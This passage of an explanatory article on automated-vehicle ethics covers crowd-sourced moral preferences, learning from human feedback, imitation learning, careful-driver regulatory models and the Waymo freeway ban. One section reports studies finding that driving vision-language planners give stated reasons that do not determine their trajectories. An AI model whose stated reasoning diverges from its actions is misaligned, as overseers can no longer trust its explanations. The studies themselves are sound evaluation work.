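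Sütfeld and colleagues gave each obstacle a single "value of life" and used Bradley and Terry's formula, with small corrections for the lane. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicted that a driver would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 91.6% of their choices correctly. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs of obstacles, predicted 89.3%. The researchers concluded that simple value-of-life models describe such choices well and could work in real vehicles, though they did not offer a finished model.

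The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because many of the choices were easy. A model given only whether a lane held an object, an animal, a person, a group or nothing was right 91.2% of the time. The study therefore shows that people would rather hit an object than a person, but it provides little evidence about whether one scale captures their choices between people. The researchers also excluded three participants because most of their choices contradicted the model. This can only have made the model look better, though the effect must be small with so few exclusions.

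With one second to decide, accuracy fell to 80.8%. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 12% of fast drives, compared with 2.8% of slow ones. These collisions were almost certainly accidental, so a model fitted to quick choices partly learns people's mistakes. Sütfeld and colleagues see this as a reason to let algorithms decide when time is short.

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer et al., 2017), a second Osnabrück study, varied the number of people in each lane. When one person stood in one lane and two or six in the other, only 7 of 189 participants hit the larger group. When the alternative to hitting people was to drive off a cliff, the best-fitting model was one in which people sacrificed themselves to save five or more. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that the results could guide how vehicles are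 programmed, but note that German law forbids weighing human lives.

People face no physical danger when they drive off a virtual cliff, and those Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers in real life. Whether the study uses a headset may matter less than this lack of danger. *How does the method change what we measure?* found that people made largely the same choices in virtual reality and in text, unlike the ethicists who judged the yellow-light story.

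### Letting millions of people vote

The Moral Machine, a game-like website, collected such choices on a far larger scale. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw 13 unavoidable accidents and chose between two outcomes for each. The accidents varied in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

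The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters.

Noothigattu and colleagues turned part of this data into a system that could make decisions. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters, and proceeded in four steps:

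1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a preference model for each voter, with weights for 23 features of the outcome.
3. Average everyone's weights into one model.
4. In a dilemma, choose the outcome that the averaged model scores highest.

The third step saves time, which matters because a vehicle about to crash cannot run a million models. The researchers also proved that, given the averaged model, many common voting rules would produce the same winner, so an engineer doesn't have to choose between them. They intended the system only for cases where the vehicle cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

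In tests, the system agreed with the voters' separate models on the winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Nobody knows how often it matched the choice the real voters would have made. The separate models are doubtful, since each voter made about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights. The researchers acknowledge this and point to later work that improved predictions by pooling information across voters. They also expect careless answers to cancel out in the average. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging does not remove a bias that most voters share.

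Averaging weights can also overrule a majority. Suppose two voters score overtaking the cyclist one point above following, and a third scores it three points below. Two of the three would vote to overtake, but the average difference is −0.33, so the car follows. Whether this is a fault depends on whether strong feelings should count for more, and whether the third voter's score reflects strong feelings or only very consistent answers.

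Averaging people's moral preferences can completely cancel out opposite ones. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes one person who would rather sacrifice pedestrians and another who would rather sacrifice passengers, though both want fewer deaths. Averaging their weights could keep the shared preference but leave the car indifferent between pedestrians and passengers, which neither person wants.

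### What a majority may not decide

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the voting system moves from describing opinions to prescribing conduct by using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues would reply that there is no agreed list of moral facts, so society's opinion is the best approximation available. This is fair where the law leaves a choice open, but human rights law does not let a majority make some choices.

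The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in how states secure it. Critics argue that a country could not use a survey favouring the young to justify letting cars systematically sacrifice old people. Germany's ethics commission likewise prohibits distinctions by age or sex in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this, but should expect a backlash if a vehicle ever sacrifices a child.

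Survey results might not protect a manufacturer in court either. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court held that judges apply this as a legal standard, so evidence of what ordinary people would actually have done is irrelevant.

Some critics add that a fixed preference reduces the victim's chance of survival from a half to zero. This argument is weaker than the main objection, because a car that always stays in its lane also gives the person in front of it no chance. The main objection is convincing against weights on age, sex and status, but it does not rule out asking people how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

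### Options missing from the question

When judging accidents, visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to say that a characteristic, such as gender, should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% chose to save women. Other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them chose that option.

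*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, argues that the wording made the new third option attractive. The first two options contained the word "kill", and the third did not. In a second study, Bigman and Gray described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. It remained the most popular choice for most characteristics, and 92.6% chose it for gender, but a small majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

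The rule "treat equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with three specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random or alternate. Their 102 participants picked the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation.

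The results for age show how much the wording of the question matters. The share of people who wanted cars to ignore age was 77% in Bigman and Gray's first study, 61% in their second and 41% in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The samples also differed, but an engineer who fitted a model to any one of these surveys would get a precise weight for age without learning that another wording might reverse it.

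Surveys about ordinary driving can fail in the same way. If people can choose only between overtaking the cyclist and following closely, many will choose to overtake, and the model will learn that they dislike waiting. But they may only dislike following closely, and would have been satisfied with dropping back if the survey had included that option.

### The Ethical Decision Head

A newer system, described in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), combines a preference model with reinforcement learning, much as developers do when they train chatbots on human feedback. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision and the vehicle must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters, college students or similar with no formal training in ethics, compared pairs of responses and chose the more ethical one. The researchers fitted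 a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, then trained a network to earn high scores from that model, plus a smaller reward for basic safety.

They then tested the network on 40 scenarios, and it chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians 42.5% of the time. When they trained the network on a reward built into the simulation instead of human feedback, this rate peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the network faithfully learned these preferences. They write that a network trained this way learns ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it.

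The network's choices fit that reading poorly, though it is possible, since many of Faulhaber's participants also sacrificed themselves. Swerving left was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on human feedback only stayed on course or swerved right. A preference for inaction would make a network avoid both swerves, and it is hard to think of a moral reason to avoid only the left. A network that always swerved left would have been correct in half of the scenarios, which is better than 42.5%.

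Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the low score well either. The correct answers minimise harm to pedestrians and don't count harm to passengers. If the raters had favoured sacrificing passengers to save pedestrians, the network should have matched those answers more closely.

A simpler explanation is that the preference model learned too little from too few people. The paper's curves show the learned reward levelling off while the true result kept getting worse, which the researchers describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences. With only two raters, one person's habits or a few careless answers could shape the reward. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding applies only to this pair, which fits poorly with their conclusion about how humans live.

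The 90.3% also needs care because it is the highest point on a training curve, whereas 42.5% is a test result. A single test on 40 scenarios could not produce 90.3%, since 36 correct answers give 90% and 37 give 92.5%. The gap between the two methods is probably real, but it shows only that a network can learn to minimise casualties when it is rewarded for doing so.

The researchers also trained a "Kantian" version, for which staying on course was always correct, and they treat its success as a check that the training worked. But it doesn't test whether the system can learn to choose different actions in different scenarios, which the other version failed to do. A better check would use artificial raters who always prefer fewer casualties and make the same number of comparisons as the two people did. If the network still never swerved left, the problem would be the method, not human morality.

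### Copying how people drive

Planners that imitate human driving don't need anyone to answer questions. A developer records what drivers did and trains a network to produce a similar trajectory from the same sensor readings. In the simplest version, training minimises the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded positions:

error = average of (predicted position − recorded position)²

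Training a network to imitate recorded driving can teach it behaviour that nobody thought to write down, such as moving over slightly beside a parked car. It can also teach bad habits, because the training error measures only how far the network's output differs from what the driver did. In the German motorway recordings, about 37% of vehicles broke the formal rule on following distance, and a network that reproduced the full range of this driving would break it about as often. A network that always copied the most common behaviour would follow the distance rule wherever most drivers did, but it would still speed wherever most drivers sped. If drivers in the recordings yield less often to some groups of pedestrians, as Himmelreich's evidence suggests, the network can learn that too.

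Imitation can produce driving that nobody would choose. Suppose that half the recorded drivers stay behind a cyclist and the other half pass with their car three metres to the left. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, a metre and a half to the left, where the car would almost touch the bicycle. Developers can avoid this by letting the network predict several trajectories, but they then need a way to choose between them, and the recordings show only how often drivers chose each one.

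The recordings also leave out the drivers' reasons. One driver may wait behind a cyclist because of a hidden driveway, and another because they are in no hurry. If the cameras don't show the driveway, the network cannot distinguish the two cases. Developers can remove reckless drives from the data or penalise violations during training, but they need a standard for what counts as reckless, which imitation cannot supply.

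### Planners that explain themselves

Some recent planners contain a language model that describes the scene and gives a reason for its decision. An engineer could check the moral judgment by reading this reason if it determined the manoeuvre, but the design of these systems gives some cause to doubt that it does. In *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), a pretrained model processes the images and text, and a separate module uses that model's internal features to produce a whole stretch of trajectory at once. The trajectory need not follow from the stated reason, even though both come from the same pretrained model.

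*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether two planners' reasoning affects their driving by replacing it with reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the planner had images of the road or a record of its own recent movements, and the paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". The inserted reasons made no measurable difference to one planner in any condition and had a small effect on the other only when the researchers removed the images.

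*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the models' unaltered reasoning with the vehicle's planned trajectory. Whenever the reasoning described a move to the left or right, the researchers checked on which side the trajectory ended. The described direction did not reliably predict the trajectory's direction.

These results don't apply to every use of a language model. In CARE-Drive, written reasons did make GPT-4.1 more likely to overtake the cyclist, but the model's answer was the decision itself, so there was no separate trajectory that could conflict with it.

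Developers are trying to make a planner's trajectory match its stated decision. *Commit2Drive* (2026) uses the stated decision to constrain the trajectory, which greatly reduced contradictions between the two. The system successfully completed 55.91% of the tests in a simulated driving benchmark, which the paper describes as competitive with the best systems. It learns to make decisions from labels based on how an expert driver moved next, so a label can record that the expert stayed behind a cyclist, but not whether the reason was patience or an oncoming car.

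*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) instead rewards a model when its reasoning makes it more confident in its planned path than reasoning for a different manoeuvre would. This encourages consistency between reasoning and path, but a consistent planner can still be wrong. Its reasoning could describe the opposite lane as clear, and it could overtake accordingly while a motorcycle approaches. Its reasoning could also name the right manoeuvre for an invented reason, which a check on the manoeuvre alone would not detect.

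### What people do, prefer and would defend

An engineer who learns from people has to decide what to learn about them. Recordings show what people do and surveys show what they say they prefer, but neither shows what they would defend after thinking about it. The same person might cross a double line to pass a cyclist when late for work, say in a survey that the car should wait, and decide on reflection that crossing is acceptable only where the road is straight and the cyclist is very slow.

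People also sometimes change their answers when a survey repeats a moral question. In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer to easy questions at least 99% of the time. Across both studies, they gave a different answer to controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also made significantly different predictions.

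Kidney allocation is very different from driving, but people probably also give inconsistent answers about finely balanced driving decisions, such as whether to overtake the cyclist. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, no model can predict their answers to it much better than that. An engineer could measure this consistency by asking people the same questions again a few days later, which the Moral Machine did not do.

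The Moral Machine did give visitors some chance to reflect on their choices. After 13 decisions, they could see the site's estimate of how much each factor mattered to them, displayed as a row of sliders, and correct it. Awad and colleagues report the final positions for 585,531 people. Most kept a preference for saving the young. Their choices had also favoured people of high status, but the most common final slider position for social status was equal treatment. This shift is more striking because the sliders started at the site's estimates, which may have influenced where people left them. A planner trained only on these people's choices would have learned to favour high status, a bias that many of them rejected when they saw it.

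An engineer could do something similar for ordinary driving. After fitting a model to someone's choices, the engineer could show how a car with those weights would pass cyclists on a straight road, before a bend and in the rain, then ask whether the person agreed with the result and why. People could object if their answers had produced a negative weight for obeying the rules, as happened with the ethicists who read the yellow-light story. This would take far longer than 13 clicks, so it would suit a few hundred people better than a million. Some would still disagree, but the engineer would know their reasons, which an average of their weights leaves out.

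## Testing whether the vehicle's conduct matches the judgment

An engineer can fit a planner to people's considered judgments and still produce a vehicle whose driving those people would condemn, because a proxy left out something relevant or a network learned the wrong pattern. Someone therefore has to compare the finished vehicle's driving with the human standard it is meant to meet. In law, that standard is usually the careful and competent driver, which UN regulators have translated into numerical criteria.

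### A careful and competent driver in numbers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to cyclists and pedestrians. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling critical situations well. It warns that an overcautious model driver would make vehicles too conservative to be useful.

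The regulation offers two models of this driver. Their main test is the cut-in, in which a slower car from the next lane moves in front of the vehicle. In Model 1, the first 37.5 centimetres of sideways movement count as ordinary wandering. Once the other car drifts further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if time-to-collision is below two seconds, but then brakes hard, at 7.6 m/s².

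The delay is 1.15 seconds however quickly the other car moves over. Suppose that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. When it leaves the wandering zone, its side is still 0.475 metres from the line:

| Other car's sideways speed | Distance moved during the delay | Distance over the line when braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.7 m |
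| 2 m/s | 2.3 m | 1.8 m |

In the last row, the whole car is in the lane before the simulated driver touches the brake.

Model 2 brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the simulated driver's path before the driver had gone past. It then compares the gap with a safe distance:

*d* = 0.75*v*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ² / 8 − *v*f² / 14 + 2

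This is close to the RSS formula without the allowance for acceleration. The rear car responds in 0.75 seconds and brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 7 m/s². If the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 108 metres. Below about 110 metres (the model adds another two), the simulated driver starts to slow down. The two models then behave very differently:

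| Gap to the merging car | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | No braking | 2.1 m/s² |
| 60 m | No braking | 4.0 m/s² |
| 18 m | 7.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

At 90 metres, a sideways drift of 20 centimetres per second is enough to make Model 2 brake, even if the other car never leaves its lane.

The regulation also tests what happens when the car ahead brakes suddenly. Model 1 starts timing the simulated driver's response when that car brakes harder than 5 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, two seconds apart, and the front car brakes at 1 g, about as hard as a car can. It stops in 46 metres, which gives the rear car 106 metres to stop in, and the simulated driver needs 103. With only one second between the cars, the rear car would have 76 metres and would crash. Under the model, that collision counts as unpreventable, although a careful driver would have stayed further back.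 The simulated driver takes over only when the emergency begins, so the regulation needs a separate rule on following distance.

### Trying the models on real near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 cut-ins from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers reconstructed each event in simulation, removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and used each model to determine when the car would brake.

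| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. Model 1 failed to prevent three of those crashes. In all three, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, and a fixed delay does the most harm in such cases. Model 2 braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that Model 2 may be too careful.

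The case against Model 1 is strong because a model of a careful driver should not crash where these human drivers, two thirds of them under 35, did not. This holds even though the drivers' perfect record is partly due to the researchers choosing near-crashes and leaving out cut-ins that ended in a collision. The comparison is weaker evidence against Model 2, since a careful driver might well brake earlier than someone who nearly crashed. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic that provides better evidence. In that study, Model 2 often braked for vehicles that never crossed the line.

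The result of a test depends on how the scenario is described as well as on the driver. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared real traffic events with the simplified versions that the regulation uses and found that the choice of parameters significantly changed the outcome of the simulations. The same collision can therefore be classed as "preventable" or "unpreventable" depending on how an engineer summarised the other car's path.

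### New rules without a fixed model

In June 2026, a UN forum approved much broader rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice for the new regulation on 30 July, and participating countries have six months from then to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

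The UN regulation on automated driving systems keeps the competent and careful driver as its standard but does not prescribe a model of that driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must instead present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is at least as safe as such a driver. A draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use a reference driver, an assessment of the vehicle's behaviour, or both, without presuming that either is better. Manufacturers would have to explain how they interpret the standard and allow for national differences.

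This avoids writing another flawed formula into law. But each manufacturer defines "careful" for itself, so two companies could meet the same standard with vehicles that drive very differently. Much depends on whether the officials who review a safety case examine its definition of the careful driver as closely as its test results.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has a separate test for legality, which a vehicle meets if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

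A standard of careful driving should cover more than crashes. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests for concentrating on collision avoidance. It outlines a framework that would also assess good driving more generally, before approval and on the road.

Some manufacturers have their own reference drivers. Waymo (2026) describes one called ReD, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD models driving as an effort to avoid surprise. The simulated driver keeps updating its expectations of other road users and brakes, swerves or does both as events depart from them. It can also slow down before a conflict develops, which Model 1 cannot do. ReD could therefore be a better benchmark than either UN model, although Waymo has an obvious interest in how its own vehicles compare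 with it. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can at least check how demanding the simulated driver is.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to learn the benchmark from large datasets of recorded driving, including drone footage. This benchmark would be realistic, but most drivers in the German motorway recordings broke at least one formal traffic rule, so a model of typical driving would not necessarily represent careful driving.

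### Testing common sense

A reference driver is most useful when another road user does something dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes tests in which another road user starts the conflict and the vehicle must react urgently. A vehicle could pass all of these tests and still make poor decisions on an empty road.

In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle's common sense needs its own test, as part of testing whether the vehicle follows the rules of the road. Examiners can give a human driver a short test because they presume that anyone who passes has enough common sense to handle new situations. De Freitas and colleagues argue that examiners should not presume this of an automated vehicle.

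The common-sense tests proposed by De Freitas and colleagues keep one feature of crash dilemmas, the use of a well-chosen situation to reveal how a driver makes decisions, but change most of the rest. A dilemma might ask whether the vehicle should hit a child or a wall. In a common-sense test, an examiner could instead roll a ball out between parked cars and check whether the vehicle slows down in case a child follows. Here the vehicle has a good option and the outcome is uncertain. De Freitas and colleagues also want driving to be comfortable, explainable in simple terms of cause and effect, and consistent across similar situations. They expect answers to be ranked from better to worse more often than sorted into right and wrong, which would suit a rule hierarchy.

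The proposal lays a foundation for a test but doesn't include a finished list of situations or a pass mark. Later work addresses the choice of situations. A team described in Virginia Tech News' *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) samples a large database of human driving to find a small set of everyday and rare cases that represents a wide range of traffic. This doesn't settle which responses show common sense. The new UN rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

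### Fewer injuries and a freeway ban

Waymo's record in November 2026 shows how far crash statistics can differ from judgments of conduct. That month, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

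On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the same company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Three of the cars had just entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to stop them from driving into construction zones.

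The order covers both commercial rides and driverless testing and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five regions where it had allowed them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

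The crash figure is compatible with the ban. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in these incidents, and an injury-crash rate counts a car that drives through a crew's work area and misses everyone as a safe trip. Even three injury crashes would hardly have changed the figure. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles (an invented rate). Over 270 million miles, they would have 1,080 and Waymo's cars would have about 194. Three more would bring Waymo's total to about 197, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

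The statistic also compares the vehicle with the average human driver, rather than a careful one. Human crash records include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a vehicle can do much better than average and still fall short of a careful driver. A careful driver does not enter a closed lane where people are working, whatever their crash record. The DMV judged the conduct and the danger it created without waiting for someone to be hurt, so moral luck did not affect its verdict. It also considered that the problem had recurred after a warning, which an onlooker would hold against a human driver too.

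The best argument against the ban is that it could cause more injuries than it prevents. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. That depends on how both perform on freeways, so a crash rate for all roads combined can't settle it. The ban is also narrow, since Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The overall crash rate would be a good reason not to ban them there, but it does little to justify how they behave around roadworks.

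### Penalties and what designers learn from them

A traffic fine is meant to change the driver's behaviour, but a driverless car has no driver to fine. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, in force since July 2026, a police officer can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict a permit. Britain's Act will let regulators fine the company responsible for an authorised vehicle, order it to correct a fault, or suspend its authorisation. A person sitting in the vehicle will not be prosecuted for how it drove itself.

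Fines and restrictions give designers different incentives. Suppose a fleet illegally crosses solid lines 200,000 times to pass cyclists, and the police notice 1% of the crossings and fine the company $200 for each one they notice. The fines total $400,000, or $2 per crossing. The company could treat this as the price of faster journeys, so the fine works like a weight in a cost function. A restriction that lasts until the company fixes the problem works more like a constraint, because the company cannot pay to continue.

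An engineer can't determine from either penalty whether the car failed to perceive the closure, failed to represent it or gave it too little weight. The new UN rules will require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, which should help to distinguish these causes. *UN Regulation No. 157* lists road construction among the events in which the system should ask the driver to take over, but a robotaxi has no driver.

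Learning from penalties also tends to produce narrow fixes. An engineer can teach a vehicle to recognise the closure that led to the last complaint, but the next closure may have flares instead of cones. The recurrence in November shows that a correction needs testing on closures that were not used to design it, though it does not prove that Waymo's fix was too narrow.

### Rating and scoring the same manoeuvres

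Such a test could measure directly whether a planner's priorities match people's judgments. The studies of driving scores by Song, Sun and their colleagues compared a general benchmark with human preferences. The same method would work for a planner's own cost function, in five steps:

1. An independent body collects traffic scenes and sets aside whole types of situation, such as roadworks, that the planner's designers do not see.
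2. For each scene, it simulates several manoeuvres, including the planner's choice, a human driver's and some that neither chose.
3. People watch each manoeuvre and rate how acceptable it is, without seeing whether it ends in a collision.
4. The planner scores the same manoeuvres with its cost function.
5. The body reports how often the two agree on which of two manoeuvres is better, and how much the raters disagree with one another.

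The comparison uses pairs because ratings and costs are on different scales. Here is an invented result for the cyclist on the road with the double line. The spread is the standard deviation of the ratings, and the planner prefers a lower cost:

| Manoeuvre | Average rating (1–10) | Spread of ratings | Planner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop back and follow | 7.8 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Pass wide across the line | 6.0 | 3.1 | 14 |
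| Follow closely | 4.6 | 1.8 | 17 |
| Squeeze past | 2.5 | 1.3 | 22 |

The four manoeuvres form six pairs, and the planner orders four of them (67%) the same way as the average rating. In one of the other two, it ranks following closely above dropping back, while the raters fairly consistently prefer the reverse. This suggests a fault, probably a missing penalty for putting pressure on the cyclist. In the second, it ranks passing wide above dropping back, but the large spread in ratings shows that the raters were divided about crossing the line. An engineer who adjusted the weights to match the average would be taking one side of that dispute without saying so.

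Because people disagree, the planner should be compared with a typical rater rather than with perfect agreement. If a typical rater sides with the majority on 80% of pairs, a planner that does so on 67% falls 13 percentage points short. Showing the same raters some of the clips again a few days later would reveal how much of the disagreement comes from individuals rating inconsistently. Using more raters also makes the average rating more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points with 30 raters and about 0.35 with 200.

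The raters should include passengers, cyclists and oncoming drivers, and each group should watch from its own position, because a pass that seems to leave plenty of room from the back seat can look alarming from a bicycle. The report should give each group's results separately. The engineer could tell half the raters that a person is driving, to check whether they judge human drivers and automated vehicles differently. The test should also repeat a few scenes as text, because changing the format reversed some effects in the simulated driving studies by Cecchini and colleagues. If the results differed between formats, the engineer would know not to rely on them.

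Setting aside whole types of situation for testing is stricter than setting aside random clips. Two clips of the same closure, filmed a minute apart, test almost the same thing, so a planner tuned on one will probably get the other right. If a planner agrees with raters on 85% of pairs in familiar situations but only 55% in roadworks it has never encountered, where guessing would give 50%, its designers have captured people's verdicts on particular scenes but not what those verdicts depend on.

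Running each scene twice, once with simulated sensors and once with the true position of every object, would separate perception faults from planner faults. A network that turns images directly into a trajectory may have no cost function to compare with people's judgments, in which case people can rate only the manoeuvres it chooses.

When the planner and the raters disagree, the raters may be wrong. They may approve of speeding, or fail to notice that a smooth pass leaves no room for error, so experts should examine the reasons for a disagreement before anyone changes a weight. For the same reason, high ratings cannot replace crash statistics. The set-aside scenes also need to be replaced after use, because once designers have studied the planner's failures on a set of roadworks, those roadworks are no longer unfamiliar.
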